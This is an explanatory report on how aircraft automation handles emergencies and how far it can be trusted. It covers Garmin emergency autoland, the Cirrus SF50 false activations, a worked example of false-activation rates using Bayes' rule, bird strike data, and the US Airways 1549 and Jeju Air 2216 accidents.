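# Automation failures in aircraft emergencies and trust in autonomous flight

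## What flight automation decides, and what a bird strike does to an aircraft

Flight automation is the onboard equipment that does work a pilot would otherwise do by hand. It holds altitude, follows a route, sets engine power and, at suitably equipped airports, lands the aircraft. Airline crews use it for most of a normal flight. Pilots still largely handle emergencies themselves, partly because nobody can list in advance every way an aircraft can break. Some manufacturers now want software to do part of that work, and an aircraft with no pilot on board would need software to do nearly all of it.

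Suppose a twin-engine jet climbing through 3,000 feet hits a flock of geese. One engine surges, the other loses some power, and one airspeed reading starts to differ from the others. A few seconds later, the navigation display shows a new route that turns back to a runway some miles behind, and the autopilot is ready to fly it. The pilots must accept or refuse the route immediately, without knowing whether the computer has accounted for the lost power.

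The scenario is a composite. The closest real incidents involved a Cirrus jet near Austin in 2024, whose automation wrongly detected an emergency; US Airways Flight 1549, which lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009; and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in 2019 after its flight controls responded to a false sensor reading. One disputed account attributes that reading to a bird.

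### How much of the scenario exists

An airliner's flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the route, calculates the path and sends it to the autopilot. It does not normally generate a diversion on its own. A pilot selects an airport, the FMS calculates the track, time and fuel, and the aircraft stays on its old route until a pilot confirms the new one.

Automation decides much more on some small aircraft. The US regulator first certified emergency autoland in 2020, in a version made by the avionics company Garmin. The system takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects no pilot activity. It picks an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lands and stops on the runway. Nobody on board has to approve the airport, though a pilot who is well can switch the system off.

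No airliner in service appears to do the same. The closest thing is the automated emergency descent that Airbus introduced on its A350-1000. If cabin pressure falls below a set limit, the system alerts the crew, and if nobody reacts within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and takes the aircraft down to a safer height (Airbus, 2018). According to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023), the crew can also start the descent with a button and the speed brakes, and the computed descent keeps clear of mountains. People still decide where to land afterwards.

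In January 2023, Airbus (2023) announced trials of DragonFly, a demonstrator from its research subsidiary UpNext, on an A350-1000 test aircraft. The trials included "automated emergency diversion in cruise". According to a companion article (Airbus, 2023), the function detects when the crew cannot control the aircraft and selects the most suitable airport, taking account of flight zones, terrain and weather. It also stays in contact with air traffic control and the airline's operations center. DragonFly was built for an incapacitated crew, not for the harder case of a damaged aircraft with two alert pilots.

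By June 2026 Airbus (2026) was listing DragonFly among its earlier projects and described its current work on camera-based landing as "far from commercial certification". The successor project, Optimate, dealt mainly with movement on the ground. Euronews (2026) reported that Airbus was testing functions on a truck equipped as an "aircraft on wheels" before deciding what to put on any aircraft. Comoglio (2026) reported in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* that the three-year project had ended by October, with 500 hours of tests on the tarmac. Airbus had planned to make an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 before deciding whether to build a product, so an airliner that diverts without being told to is still at the demonstration stage and is not for sale.

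### What each system takes in, decides and commands

Five systems matter for the scenario. They differ in what information reaches them and in what they can move.

| System | Takes in | Decides | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Height, heading, speed and attitude; a target from the crew or the FMS | How to reach or hold the target | The flight controls |
| Autothrottle | Speed and engine readings; a target speed or thrust | How much power the target needs | The engines |
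| Flight management system | The stored route, position, wind, fuel, and figures the crew types in | The path, and the speed along it | Targets for the autopilot and autothrottle |
| Flight envelope protection | Speed, bank, angle of attack, and the pilot's own control input | Whether that input would carry the aircraft past a limit | A smaller control movement than the pilot asked for, or an opposing one |
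| Emergency autoland | Signs of pilot activity, position, weather, terrain, runway data, fuel | Whether to take over, and where to land | Flight controls, engine power, radio calls, landing gear and brakes |

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so envelope protection depends heavily on measuring this angle correctly. The autopilot and autothrottle work in modes. A mode is the rule a system is currently following, such as holding a descent angle or a descent rate. The same number dialled into the panel can produce very different flight paths under different modes.

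The table has no entry for damage. The FMS can plan a route from one airport to another, but it assumes the aircraft is undamaged. Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer then at the University of Michigan, argued that the automation of the time was "rigid" because designers preferred simplicity to adaptability, so a jammed control surface or a loss of thrust called for a human pilot's ingenuity. In *Certifiable Autonomous Flight Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Atkins (2011) traced part of the problem to the models inside autopilots, which assume steady flight in an intact aircraft. Emergency autoland has since automated the choice of airport, but it was designed for a working aircraft with an incapacitated pilot, so it does not really answer her objection.

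### Four degrees of authority

A system that computes a good route may still lack the authority to fly it. In practice, how much authority it has depends on what happens if the pilots do nothing.

At the lowest level of automation, the system advises the crew, and if they ignore the advice, the aircraft carries on as before. The Airbus A320 has a warning computer that detects a failure and displays it with the actions the crew should take. *US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, an accident review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this computer and adds that the aircraft does not detect some abnormal events. For those, the crew turn to a printed handbook.

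In a diversion, the flight management system (FMS) acts only with consent. It computes the new route, but the current route stays active until a pilot confirms the change.

If a system acts unless vetoed, however, it goes ahead when nobody responds. The A350's emergency descent does this after its 15-second wait, and emergency autoland does it when it takes over by itself. Narayan and Dogramadzi (2013), in *Enabling autonomous flight capabilities onboard commercial aircraft to improve safety*, proposed an FMS that would work this way during hijackings and loss of cabin pressure. It would fly the aircraft to a predefined destination while leaving a human decision maker, such as an air traffic controller, enough time to object. They called this "management by exception" and demonstrated it only in simulation. The veto could be held on the ground because, in a hijacking, the person at the controls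 may be someone who should not have it.

Finally, a system may act without allowing a human veto. Flight envelope protection on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's stick inputs into control surface movements, comes close to this in normal operation. However hard the pilot pulls back, the aircraft will not exceed its limiting angle of attack unless a failure removes the protection or the crew deliberately switches off the computers that provide it. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have similar protection, but a pilot can override it with extra force. When an unmanned aircraft loses its radio link, nobody can veto its actions, even if its designers intended to allow it.

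Whether consent is safer than a veto depends on which mistake is more likely. If the crew have passed out, a system that waits for consent will not act before the aircraft crashes. If the crew are awake and the computer is wrong, a system that acts unless vetoed gives them one more fault to find at the worst time. The length of the countdown also matters. At high altitude, a person without oxygen may have 15 seconds or less of useful consciousness, so the A350's 15-second wait is about long enough to conclude that a silent crew is incapacitated. After a bird strike, there is no similar limit to base the countdown on. A jet without thrust at 3,000 feet will be down in three or four minutes, and while the crew check the computer's proposal, they lose height they may need for a better one.

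### What birds damage

Bird strikes are common and mostly harmless. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* lists about 24,500 reported wildlife strikes to civil aircraft at US airports in 2025 and about 344,000 since 1990, nearly all involving birds. Worldwide, wildlife strikes to civil and military aircraft killed more than 655 people between 1990 and 2025, including 179 in one crash at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024.

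The share of reported strikes that damaged the aircraft fell from 18 percent in 1995 to 4 percent in 2024, as people reported many more strikes by small birds, which rarely cause damage. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) also gives the rate of damaging strikes at airports certificated for passenger service, which hardly changed: 1.40 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2000 and 1.46 in 2024. Airports have held damage steady near the ground even as the numbers of many large birds grew. Above 1,500 feet, where airport staff can do little about birds, damaging strikes have become more frequent.

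About 71 percent of bird strikes on transport aircraft happen at or below 500 feet, but the 29 percent above that height account for 46 percent of the damaging strikes. As a jet climbs past 500 feet, strikes therefore become less common, but each one is more likely to cause damage.

The most serious effect of a bird strike is loss of thrust. A jet engine has a large fan at the front. Most of the air behind the fan goes around the engine's core through a bypass duct, and the rest enters the core, where the engine compresses it and burns fuel in it to produce the power that turns the fan. A bird that goes down the bypass duct usually comes out of the back, but one that enters the core can break compressor blades, and the engine may then stall or lose thrust. To be certified, engines of the A320's size must keep giving adequate power after taking in small and medium flocking birds. The large-bird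 test uses one four-pound bird in one engine, although a Canada goose can weigh more than 14 pounds. To pass, the engine must not throw dangerous fragments through its casing, but it does not have to keep producing thrust.

Bird strikes rarely damage more than one engine. In 35 years of US data, 5,522 strikes damaged an engine and 182 of these, about five a year, damaged more than one. A damaged engine may also still deliver useful power. But most aircraft now have fewer engines to spare. In 1965 about 94 percent of turbine-powered transport aircraft in the United States had three or four engines; by 2022 the figure was 3 percent. Two engines are enough because modern engines are far more reliable than the old ones, but that reliability is little guide to what happens when a flock hits both.

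Birds also hit the sensors. The FAA database records 928 strikes on pitot tubes, the small forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and 214 on angle-of-attack vanes, which pivot in the airflow beside the nose. Together these make up well under half a percent of all reports, and many of the sensors presumably survived. These strikes matter more than their number suggests because the autopilot, the autothrottle and the envelope protection all rely on such readings. In February 2024 a Boeing 737-800 struck a bird during its take-off run and returned to the airport, where inspectors found remains inside a pitot tube. Airliners carry several of each sensor so that one bad reading will stand out from the others. This works best when sensors fail independently, but a flock can hit several at once.

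A damaged windscreen hardly affects the flight software but may disable the pilot supervising it. Windscreens are among the parts that birds hit most often. In September 2024, a small business jet approaching an airport in Arkansas hit migrating hawks at 5,800 feet, which damaged its windshield, nose and fuselage. The following month, a duck came through the lower window of a medical helicopter at midnight, and the pilot made an emergency landing with the remains at his feet. The database also holds 60 cases of smoke entering the cockpit or cabin after a strike. A design that relies on the pilot to veto the software's decisions won't work if a strike leaves the pilot unable to see or breathe.

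### From detection to handover

Whether a pilot or an automated system handles an emergency, the work has five steps: detect the emergency, work out what has failed, choose a landing site, fly the path to it, and hand control back. Atkins described a planner that covers the middle steps for an aircraft with degraded performance. It determines what the damaged aircraft can still do, selects a nearby landing site, and then builds a flight plan the aircraft can follow. She noted that pilots go through the same steps, and judged that existing technology could already automate all of them. In her view, the unsolved problem was proving that a system could recognize and handle a wide enough range of abnormal situations with no human pilot as backup.

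That proof has to start with detection, which her sequence assumes. An emergency system may miss a real emergency, or it may take over a healthy aircraft from a healthy pilot, an error known as false activation.

Working out what has failed means finding the aircraft's new limits, which can be strange. Atkins showed that an F-16 fighter with one aileron (the surface that rolls the aircraft) jammed at 10 degrees could hold steady, straight flight only at slow speeds, so a computer using the normal limits would steer it into a loss of control. This step fails when the strike also damages the instruments that would reveal the problem, or when an engine keeps turning and seems to be working but gives too little thrust to hold height.

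An error there can affect the choice of landing place. Without engine power, an aircraft can reach only its glide footprint, the area within gliding distance of its current height and position. A planner that assumes thrust the engines can no longer produce may pick a runway outside that area, and by the time the shortfall becomes clear, the aircraft may have lost the height it needed to reach anywhere else.

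Autopilots fly paths every day, but an autopilot in the wrong mode can fail to follow a sound path. For example, it might hold a rate of descent when the crew meant to set a descent angle.

Automation can hand control back to the pilots at any moment, because it often disconnects when it reaches a situation it cannot handle. The pilots then have to fly an aircraft that may be slow, turning or badly out of balance, and deal with a problem that the automation had been managing without them. The handover fails when they do not know what the automation was doing, or are too low to find out in time.

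## When the automation wrongly detects an emergency

On September 14, 2024, a Cirrus SF50, a small single-engine jet equipped with emergency autoland, was approaching Austin-Bergstrom International Airport in Texas on a private flight from Cincinnati. It was midday, the visibility was good, and the pilot was alone. About nine nautical miles from the airport, something the pilot took for a bird struck the right side of the windscreen. The pilot was unhurt, but the autoland system soon began to take over the aircraft.

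The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took the timing from the aircraft's maintenance computer. According to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the jet was about 1,540 feet above the ground and flying at 167 knots when the message "Emergency Autoland Activating" appeared in the cockpit. The system activated 10 seconds later, and the pilot switched it off after about another 10 seconds. Four or five seconds after that, the message reappeared, and 10 seconds later the system activated again. The pilot switched it off after 9 seconds. It stayed off, and he landed normally. The episode lasted about 44 seconds, during which the aircraft flew about two nautical miles.

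Nobody has established what hit the aircraft or why the autoland activated. A photograph from Cirrus showed scrapes and smears of blue, red and white running diagonally up the windscreen, which a bird would be unlikely to leave. The pilot also found an oily residue but wiped it off without keeping a sample. More than two years after the event, the NTSB does not appear to have published a final report.

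### What can trigger emergency autoland

On the SF50, the system can start in three ways. Somebody can press a button on the cabin ceiling, about two feet behind the top of the windscreen. It also starts if the autopilot's level mode, which holds the wings level and the altitude steady, stays on for a minute, or if the aircraft descends through 15,000 feet in emergency descent mode, the response to a loss of cabin pressure.

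Emergency descent is very unlikely to explain an activation at 1,540 feet. Level mode is also an unlikely cause, at least of the second activation, because the warning returned within five seconds of the first cancellation, before another minute had passed. The remaining possibilities are a press of the button or a fault that had the same effect. The impact damaged the sun visor near the top of the windscreen, not far from the button, so a connection is plausible, but the NTSB has not confirmed one.

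The automatic triggers include checks that the button lacks. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes a system that senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and activates only if the pilot then gives no input. The sequence is longer at high altitude. In an example from Plane & Pilot's *Piper M600 SLS*, an aircraft is cruising at 20,000 feet with no sign of activity from the pilot. The system tries to get the pilot's attention, descends, and waits again before it begins the landing procedure. Manufacturers choose different waiting times. According to Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, Piper requires two minutes of level mode, twice as long as Cirrus, and sets the emergency descent trigger at 14,100 feet.

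An untrained passenger has to be able to use the activation button, so it must be simple to operate. On the Cirrus, the main protection against mistaken activation is a 10-second warning, during which the pilot can cancel with the red autopilot disconnect button on the side stick. The pilot can also cancel with the disconnect button at any time afterwards.

If nobody cancels the activation, the system sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code on controllers' screens, and transmits a Mayday on the pilot's last selected frequency and on the emergency frequency. According to the FAA, the system waits 25 seconds after the first call to give controllers time to move other traffic before the aircraft turns. The aircraft then follows satellite guidance to the runway the system has chosen. Both Austin activations ended well within the 25 seconds, so the aircraft probably never began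 to turn toward an airport, though it may have had time to transmit a Mayday.

A false activation would be more disruptive if it continued to landing. The system does not check notices about closed runways, cannot see other traffic, and is not connected to the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. It may land against the flow of other aircraft, will not change its route when a controller asks, and stays on the runway after stopping. These risks are acceptable if the pilot is unconscious, but a false activation adds them to a flight whose pilot is fine. Controllers may struggle to tell the difference because the automated call announces "pilot incapacitation" whatever the pilot's condition. The international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) warned in *C.5.9 ATM Consideration* that the people who manage air traffic are still not well informed about such systems.

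### A parachute that nobody had fired

A false detection did far more damage on November 25, 2022. Another SF50, operated by the air taxi company Verijet, took off from Indianapolis Regional Airport with only its pilot on board.

The SF50 carries a parachute large enough to lower the whole aircraft, and the pilot fires it by pulling a handle in the cabin ceiling. The parachute should open only below about 135 knots, so if the aircraft is flying faster, an autopilot mode slows it down first. The mode levels the wings, cuts the engine to idle and raises the nose toward 30 degrees. It engages when the parachute's electronics signal activation, provided the autopilot is already on or the aircraft is more than 200 feet above the ground.

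In the Indiana accident, nobody had pulled the handle. According to the onboard recorder data in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary CEN23FA045*, which reproduces the NTSB's final findings, the mode engaged at about 226 feet, shortly after takeoff. The throttle moved back toward idle and the nose started to rise.

Five seconds later, an alert warned the pilot that the landing gear was up. This was a side effect of the low throttle, since the alert comes on when the wheels are up and the throttle is low, and it gave no information about the parachute mode. He pushed the throttle to takeoff power for about two seconds, but it went back to idle when he let go. He tried again about 10 seconds later, with the same result, then pushed it forward and held it there. A stall warning sounded for a second. He did not press the autopilot disconnect button until about 26 seconds after the mode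 engaged, when the aircraft was at 570 feet and flying at 116 knots.

By then the autopilot had also moved the pitch trim, which sets the nose position the aircraft tends to hold, to full nose-up. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft pitched up and rolled. The pilot thought this was a stall and pulled the parachute handle. The jet came down in a retention pond, and he was unhurt. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Cirrus SF50 Vision Jet G2 N15VJ, Friday 25 November 2022* lists the aircraft as written off.

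The pilot remembered the order of events differently. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the accident records that he told investigators he had tried the disconnect button first, pressing and releasing it and then holding it down. The recorder shows no press until the end. He also recalled engaging the autopilot at around 800 feet, a height the aircraft never reached before the parachute opened. Neither discrepancy suggests dishonesty, since he had less than half a minute, close to the ground, to work out why his aircraft was climbing steeply with no power.

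Investigators found corrosion on a circuit card that helped power the control box for the parachute system (CAPS). In tests, a momentary break in the box's power or ground connection made it falsely send the "CAPS Activated" signal, which continued after the power came back. While the signal lasted, the autopilot would try to re-enter the emergency mode after a brief press of the disconnect button. To prevent this, the pilot had to hold the button down for five seconds.

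The NTSB named the corrosion as the probable cause and the pilot's failure to recognize the mode as a contributing factor. The second finding seems a little harsh. He did have a clue, because "CAPS" would have appeared at the top of his main display. But the manual listed the five-second fix under a "CAPS Activated" warning message, and investigators could not tell whether that message ever appeared. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Cirrus Design Corporation Airplanes* (2023) states that the agency had no data showing that the pilot received any message about a malfunction of the mode.

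The FAA had also learned of a second SF50 that pitched up by itself shortly after takeoff, where the pilot intervened manually. In March 2023 the FAA ordered owners to disable the mode within 25 flight hours, as an interim measure that it estimated would affect 365 aircraft on the US register. Cirrus later redesigned the circuit so that a brief loss of power or ground could not create the signal, and designed an enclosure and a protective coating for the card.

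Three earlier incidents led the FAA (2019) to order new angle-of-attack sensors for the SF50, because the stall protection could engage in normal flight. The probable cause was a pair of screws inside the sensor that the supplier may not have tightened or glued properly. In one incident, the nose pushed down several times, and the pilot stopped it by holding the disconnect button. Counting Austin, SF50 pilots have reported at least six flights on which an emergency function activated without an emergency.

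### Why most activations can be false

Engineers could prevent nearly all false activations by making the triggers very strict, but the system would then miss emergencies that can kill everyone on board. In September 2022, a business jet carrying unconscious people crashed into the Baltic Sea. Erenstein (2022) pointed out that emergency autoland is meant to prevent this kind of accident. A looser trigger catches more of these cases but also takes over more flights that have no emergency.

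Two numbers describe how well a trigger performs. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real emergencies in which it activates. Its false activation rate, *f*, is the share of normal flights on which it activates anyway. (Statisticians more often quote the specificity, which is 1 − *f*.) Neither number tells a pilot or controller how likely it is that a particular activation is real. That also depends on *p*, the share of flights on which the emergency occurs. Bayes' rule combines the three:

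P(emergency, given activation) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, and that the system catches 99 percent of these cases but activates wrongly on one normal flight in 100,000. Its specificity is then 99.999 percent, which sounds nearly perfect.

In 100 million flights, there would be 100 real emergencies. The system would catch 99 of them and miss one. It would also activate on about 1,000 flights with healthy pilots. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 activations, or 9 percent, would be for real emergencies. The table shows how that share changes with the false activation rate.

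| False activations (illustrative) | Real emergencies caught per 100 million flights | False activations per 100 million flights | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 normal flights | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99 | 10 | 91% |

False activations have to be about as rare as the emergency itself for even half of the activations to be real. Detecting more of the real emergencies hardly helps. If the system caught all 100 instead of 99, the share of real activations in the second row would still be 9 percent.

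A trigger that is usually wrong may still be worth having. In the second row, the system rescues 99 aircraft and takes control of 1,000 healthy ones. If one false activation in 1,000 ended in a crash, the system would destroy one aircraft for every 99 it saved. If one in ten did, it would destroy 100, and the flying public would be safer without it. This assumes that every detected emergency ends in a safe landing, which is optimistic. The tolerable rate of false activations therefore depends on how much harm each one does, and the two Cirrus systems differ greatly in this. Autoland starts with a warning and a radio call, and its two activations at Austin did no damage. The parachute mode started by cutting the power and raising the nose at 226 feet. Of the two cases the FAA knew about when it issued its order, one destroyed an aircraft.

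The real rates for autoland are unknown. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported a single recorded real-world activation, evidently leaving out Austin. In the activation it counted, a King Air landed near Denver in December 2025 after losing cabin pressure, but the crew were conscious, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. There is therefore no publicly known case so far of the system rescuing an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated. This proves little, because there have been so few flights and pilot incapacitation is rare.

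The second row may be too pessimistic for autoland. Assuming 200 flights a year for each of 2,500 aircraft, one false activation in 100,000 flights would mean five a year across the fleet, but only the Austin flight has become widely known. Either the true rate is lower or pilots cancel some activations that never reach the news. There seems to be no public count of such cancellations.

### What the remedies cost

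Requiring a second, independent sign of trouble reduces false activations, but it also makes the system miss more real emergencies. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of two signals falsely indicates an emergency on one normal flight in 1,000 and detects 95 percent of real emergencies. If their errors are independent and the system acts only when both indicate an emergency, false activations fall to one normal flight in a million, but the share of real emergencies missed rises from 5 percent to about 10 percent.

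Independence is also hard to achieve. If one in ten of the first signal's errors has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a bird strike, the two signals are wrong together on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent.

In Indiana, a separate sensor on the parachute handle would probably have been enough, because it would have shown that the handle had not moved. But if that sensor failed, a pilot who really did pull the handle might not get the automatic slowing. At Austin, the system could have checked for recent side stick movements before accepting the button press. That check would be risky in a real emergency, because a pilot who is having a seizure or has slumped over the controls may also be moving the stick. A passenger who presses the button in that situation needs the system to override the pilot.

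A delay gives a healthy pilot time to object, but it also adds risk, which depends mostly on height. In cruise, an extra 10 seconds matters little to an aircraft that is flying steadily with an unconscious pilot, and even the one-minute wait in level mode is acceptable. The same wait is much more dangerous near the ground. An aircraft at 1,540 feet, descending steadily at 700 feet per minute, has a little over two minutes left. If the pilot collapses there and the aircraft keeps descending smoothly, neither automatic trigger that the NTSB lists for the SF50 is certain to act in time, and the system may start only if a passenger presses the button.

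A delay is more dangerous with the parachute. An aircraft falling out of control at an illustrative 6,000 feet per minute loses 1,000 feet in 10 seconds, which is more height than the Indiana aircraft had. A 10-second countdown after the pilot pulls the handle would be too long, and this may be why the mode had none. A shorter pause before the throttle moved, with a clear spoken warning that the parachute mode was starting, might have been enough in Indiana, but it would delay help for every pilot who pulls the handle in a real emergency at low height.

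Easy cancellation worked at Austin, where the pilot had one button under his hand and knew what it did. He still had to press it twice, because cancelling did not remove whatever had caused the activation. A system could stay off after the first cancellation, but then it would not reactivate if the pilot lost consciousness a minute later. It could also let any movement of the controls cancel it, which would help a startled pilot but would be dangerous if a frightened passenger grabbed the stick.

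The parachute mode, by contrast, was hard to override. Pushing the throttle forward did not release it, and after a brief press of the disconnect button it could still re-engage. These choices make sense if the handle really has been pulled, since an accidental knock should not stop the aircraft from slowing down. When the signal was false, they hindered the pilot, who tried the throttle first, as many pilots would when they lose power after takeoff. Startled pilots also tend to take longer than designers expect to find the right control, and a five-second hold that is reasonable in a manual is very long at 570 feet.

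Regulators can always turn the function off, as the FAA did with the SF50's parachute mode in 2023. Until the redesign, the autopilot would no longer slow the aircraft for the parachute if a pilot was in real trouble at high speed. The FAA judged this the smaller risk, which seems right given two uncommanded pitch-ups below 1,000 feet and the corrosion found on other aircraft.

Cancelling a false activation is harder on aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote pilot could press an equivalent button, but only after noticing the error and only if the radio link was working. If nobody had intervened in Indiana, the mode would have kept the nose high and the engine at idle until the speed fell below 60 knots, a few hundred feet up. The parachute presumably would not have deployed, since no one had pulled the handle. An aircraft with no pilot on board needs a false activation rate that is low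 enough without a person to correct errors, and to achieve that, designers will have to use better sensors or accept more missed emergencies.

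## Working out what has failed after a bird strike

When an emergency is real, the next job is to find out what the aircraft can still do, because that limits where it can go. After a bird strike the main unknown is thrust. For each foot of height it loses at a steady speed, an aircraft moves forward by roughly

L / (D − T) feet,

where L is lift, D is drag and T is the remaining thrust. Take a jet at 3,000 feet whose lift is 17 times its drag, a plausible figure for an airliner. With no thrust, it can cover about 8.4 nautical miles in still air without turning. With half the thrust it needs to hold its height, it covers twice that distance. If thrust equals drag, it does not have to come down at all.

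A computer that assumes half thrust when there is none might pick a runway 12 nautical miles away, and the aircraft would reach the ground more than three miles short of it. A computer that wrongly assumes there is no thrust puts an aircraft with a usable engine into a field or a river. Neither route contains a navigation error, so a pilot who checks only the route will not find the mistake.

### What the engine instruments can show

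Sensors on a modern jet engine measure temperatures, pressures, vibration and shaft speeds. A digital controller regulates the fuel, and the cockpit displays show the main readings and warn the crew when something is abnormal. The crew can usually tell from this information that an engine is in trouble, but it is a poor guide to what has broken inside and whether a restart would help.

The crew of US Airways 1549 faced this limit in 2009. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA, explains that both engines lost most of their power when the aircraft hit geese at 2,818 feet, but their shafts kept turning and the fuel kept burning. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight them, which could not work because they had never gone out and no pilot could have repaired the damage from the cockpit. The aircraft landed on the water about three and a half minutes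 after the strike.

The checklist did not help much. Airbus had designed it for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time for several restart attempts. It had three parts over three pages, and the crew completed most of the first part before they were too low to continue. The NTSB still judged it the most suitable checklist in the handbook, and asked the FAA to require a version for low altitude. A NASA representative had also suggested building exits into checklists, such as an instruction to skip to a later step below 3,000 feet. An exit based on height is much easier to write than one based on damage, because every aircraft can measure its height.

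In 2010, no commercial engine could identify the type of damage and advise the crew. In 1998 the US Navy, with industry and the FAA, had begun developing software that would infer the damage from existing sensors and adjust the engine's controls to suit. The team demonstrated it successfully on a fighter engine. NASA started a similar project on an airliner engine in 2002, and another followed on a helicopter engine in 2007. All three ended for lack of money. The NTSB asked the FAA to help finish the work and then to require the technology on airliners.

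More than 16 years later, there is little public sign of a finished product, and no airliner in service appears to show its crew what kind of damage a bird has done. *Predicting and mitigating failures on the flight deck*, a study by Banks, Allison and colleagues led from the University of Southampton, reported that such technology was in development and that a manufacturer was reviewing the team's proposals for an engine-health display.

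A crew may not need a full diagnosis. If birds have hit both engines, the crew urgently needs to know which one is giving more useful thrust, and ordinary instruments should often show this. But the crew may have only seconds to read them, and may get the comparison wrong.

### Jeju Air Flight 2216

On December 29, 2024, a Boeing 737-800 of the South Korean airline Jeju Air was approaching Muan from Bangkok with 181 people on board. The timeline in *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, an article on the Kazakh news site Мой ГОРОД, starts at 8:58:11, when the pilots discussed a flock of birds below them. They broke off the landing and hit birds during the go-around. Both engines kept running but vibrated, and the right one ran unevenly and gave off flames and thick black smoke. At 8:58:45 the pilots shut down the left engine.

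The flight recorders stopped five seconds later, when the aircraft was at about 500 feet and 160 knots. The pilots made a Mayday call six seconds after that. They then asked to land from the opposite direction and touched down with the wheels up, about 1.2 kilometers past the start of the runway. The aircraft slid off the far end and hit a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 people, and two cabin crew survived.

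Investigators found feathers and blood in both engines. They have reported that the crew shut down the less damaged engine, the left one, but have not publicly explained why the crew chose it. When they tried to present this finding in July 2025, the families objected because they thought it blamed the pilots before anyone had dealt with the other causes, and the briefing did not go ahead. The investigation board also belonged at the time to the ministry responsible for the airport's safety rules. Jeju Air's pilots' union called the finding misleading, since birds had entered both engines. The union has a point, because the less damaged engine could still have been badly damaged. The public has seen little of the data that would show how much thrust either engine could have produced.

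Crews have shut down the wrong engine before. In 1989, the pilots of a 737 near Kegworth, England, shut down a healthy engine after a fan blade broke in the other, and 47 people died. A TransAsia crew made a similar mistake in Taipei in 2015, and 43 people died. Those crews each had one healthy engine, but the Jeju Air pilots had to compare two that were both vibrating, and they could not see either from the cockpit.

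The pilots may have misjudged which engine was worse, or they may have judged correctly and moved the wrong control. Newsbomb's *Έρευνα Νew York Times*, a Greek summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a reconstruction of the cockpit in which the right engine's vibration reading is at its maximum. If the reconstruction is accurate, the display indicated that the right engine was worse. A clearer display might have prevented a misreading, but only a check on the controls would have caught the pilots moving the wrong one.

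The newspaper concluded that the pilots seem to have made the crisis worse by acting too fast, though it also blamed regulators and other people's decisions. The pilots called for the go-around nine seconds after spotting the birds, which the paper considered a possible first mistake. A retired instructor told the paper that pilots learn to wait and work out what has happened before they act. Waiting is harder to recommend at 500 feet, but it would have made sense before the engine shutdown. An engine that shakes and smokes may still be producing thrust, and at that height the aircraft may need all of that thrust.

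The recorders captured nothing from the last four minutes and seven seconds of the flight, so they don't show what thrust the right engine gave, whether the pilots tried to restart the left one, or why the wheels stayed up. The recorders run on the aircraft's electrical supply, so the right engine's generator may have failed too. The evidence that the less damaged engine was shut down is fairly strong, but it is unclear how much the shutdown contributed to the outcome.

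The concrete structure is a separate cause, and possibly the reason the crash was so deadly. Origo's *179-en haltak meg a repülőgép-balesetben, súlyos szabálytalanságot tárt fel a vizsgálat* (2026) reports that state auditors found the transport ministry had it built to save money, without properly checking the rules, which require such structures to break apart easily. The auditors counted 14 antenna installations at eight airports that did not comply. According to a simulation report described in Kıbrıs Genç TV's *Güney Kore'de 179 kişinin öldüğü Jeju Air faciasında yolcuların kurtulma ihtimali*, the aircraft would have slid another 630 meters on flat ground and stopped, and everyone on board would probably have survived.

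That result is now less certain. Segye Ilbo's *무안공항 로컬라이저 문제 알고도 '적법' 자료…국토부직원 7명 송치* reported in August 2026 that the investigators had decided to repeat the crash simulations. Police had by then referred seven ministry officials to prosecutors, but only over press statements claiming that the structure met the rules. Police will probably have to wait for the investigators before reaching conclusions about the crash itself.

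The final report on the Jeju Air crash at Muan airport was once expected by June 2026 but has not appeared. The new deadline is June 2027, according to Pressian's *무안공항 참사 유가족 "책임 다하지 않는 정부는 기념할 자격 없다*, published on November 30, 2026. At that time, prosecutors had indicted nobody, and the families were boycotting the official memorial and wanted investigators to examine every possible cause, including pilot error, aircraft defects and bird control. Investigators planned to brief the families on a factual report before the end of the year, according to SBS's *제주항공 참사 조사 결과 연내 보고…한 총리 "유족과 소통*. Such delays are common. International practice is to publish within a year, but an airline association's safety director said about half of investigated accidents ever get a final report, according to The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*.

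### Where a crew can go wrong

Banks and colleagues studied a scenario close to what happened at Muan. A twin-engine airliner is climbing through about 600 feet when a flock of birds hits both engines. In workshops, seven airline pilots with 2,500 to 26,000 flying hours described how they would respond. The researchers combined their answers with published checklists and used hierarchical task analysis to break the response into small tasks, such as reading an engine's temperature or placing a hand on a fuel switch. For each task, they recorded which failures from a standard list could plausibly occur. An experienced airline pilot reviewed the results and helped rate each failure for likelihood and severity.

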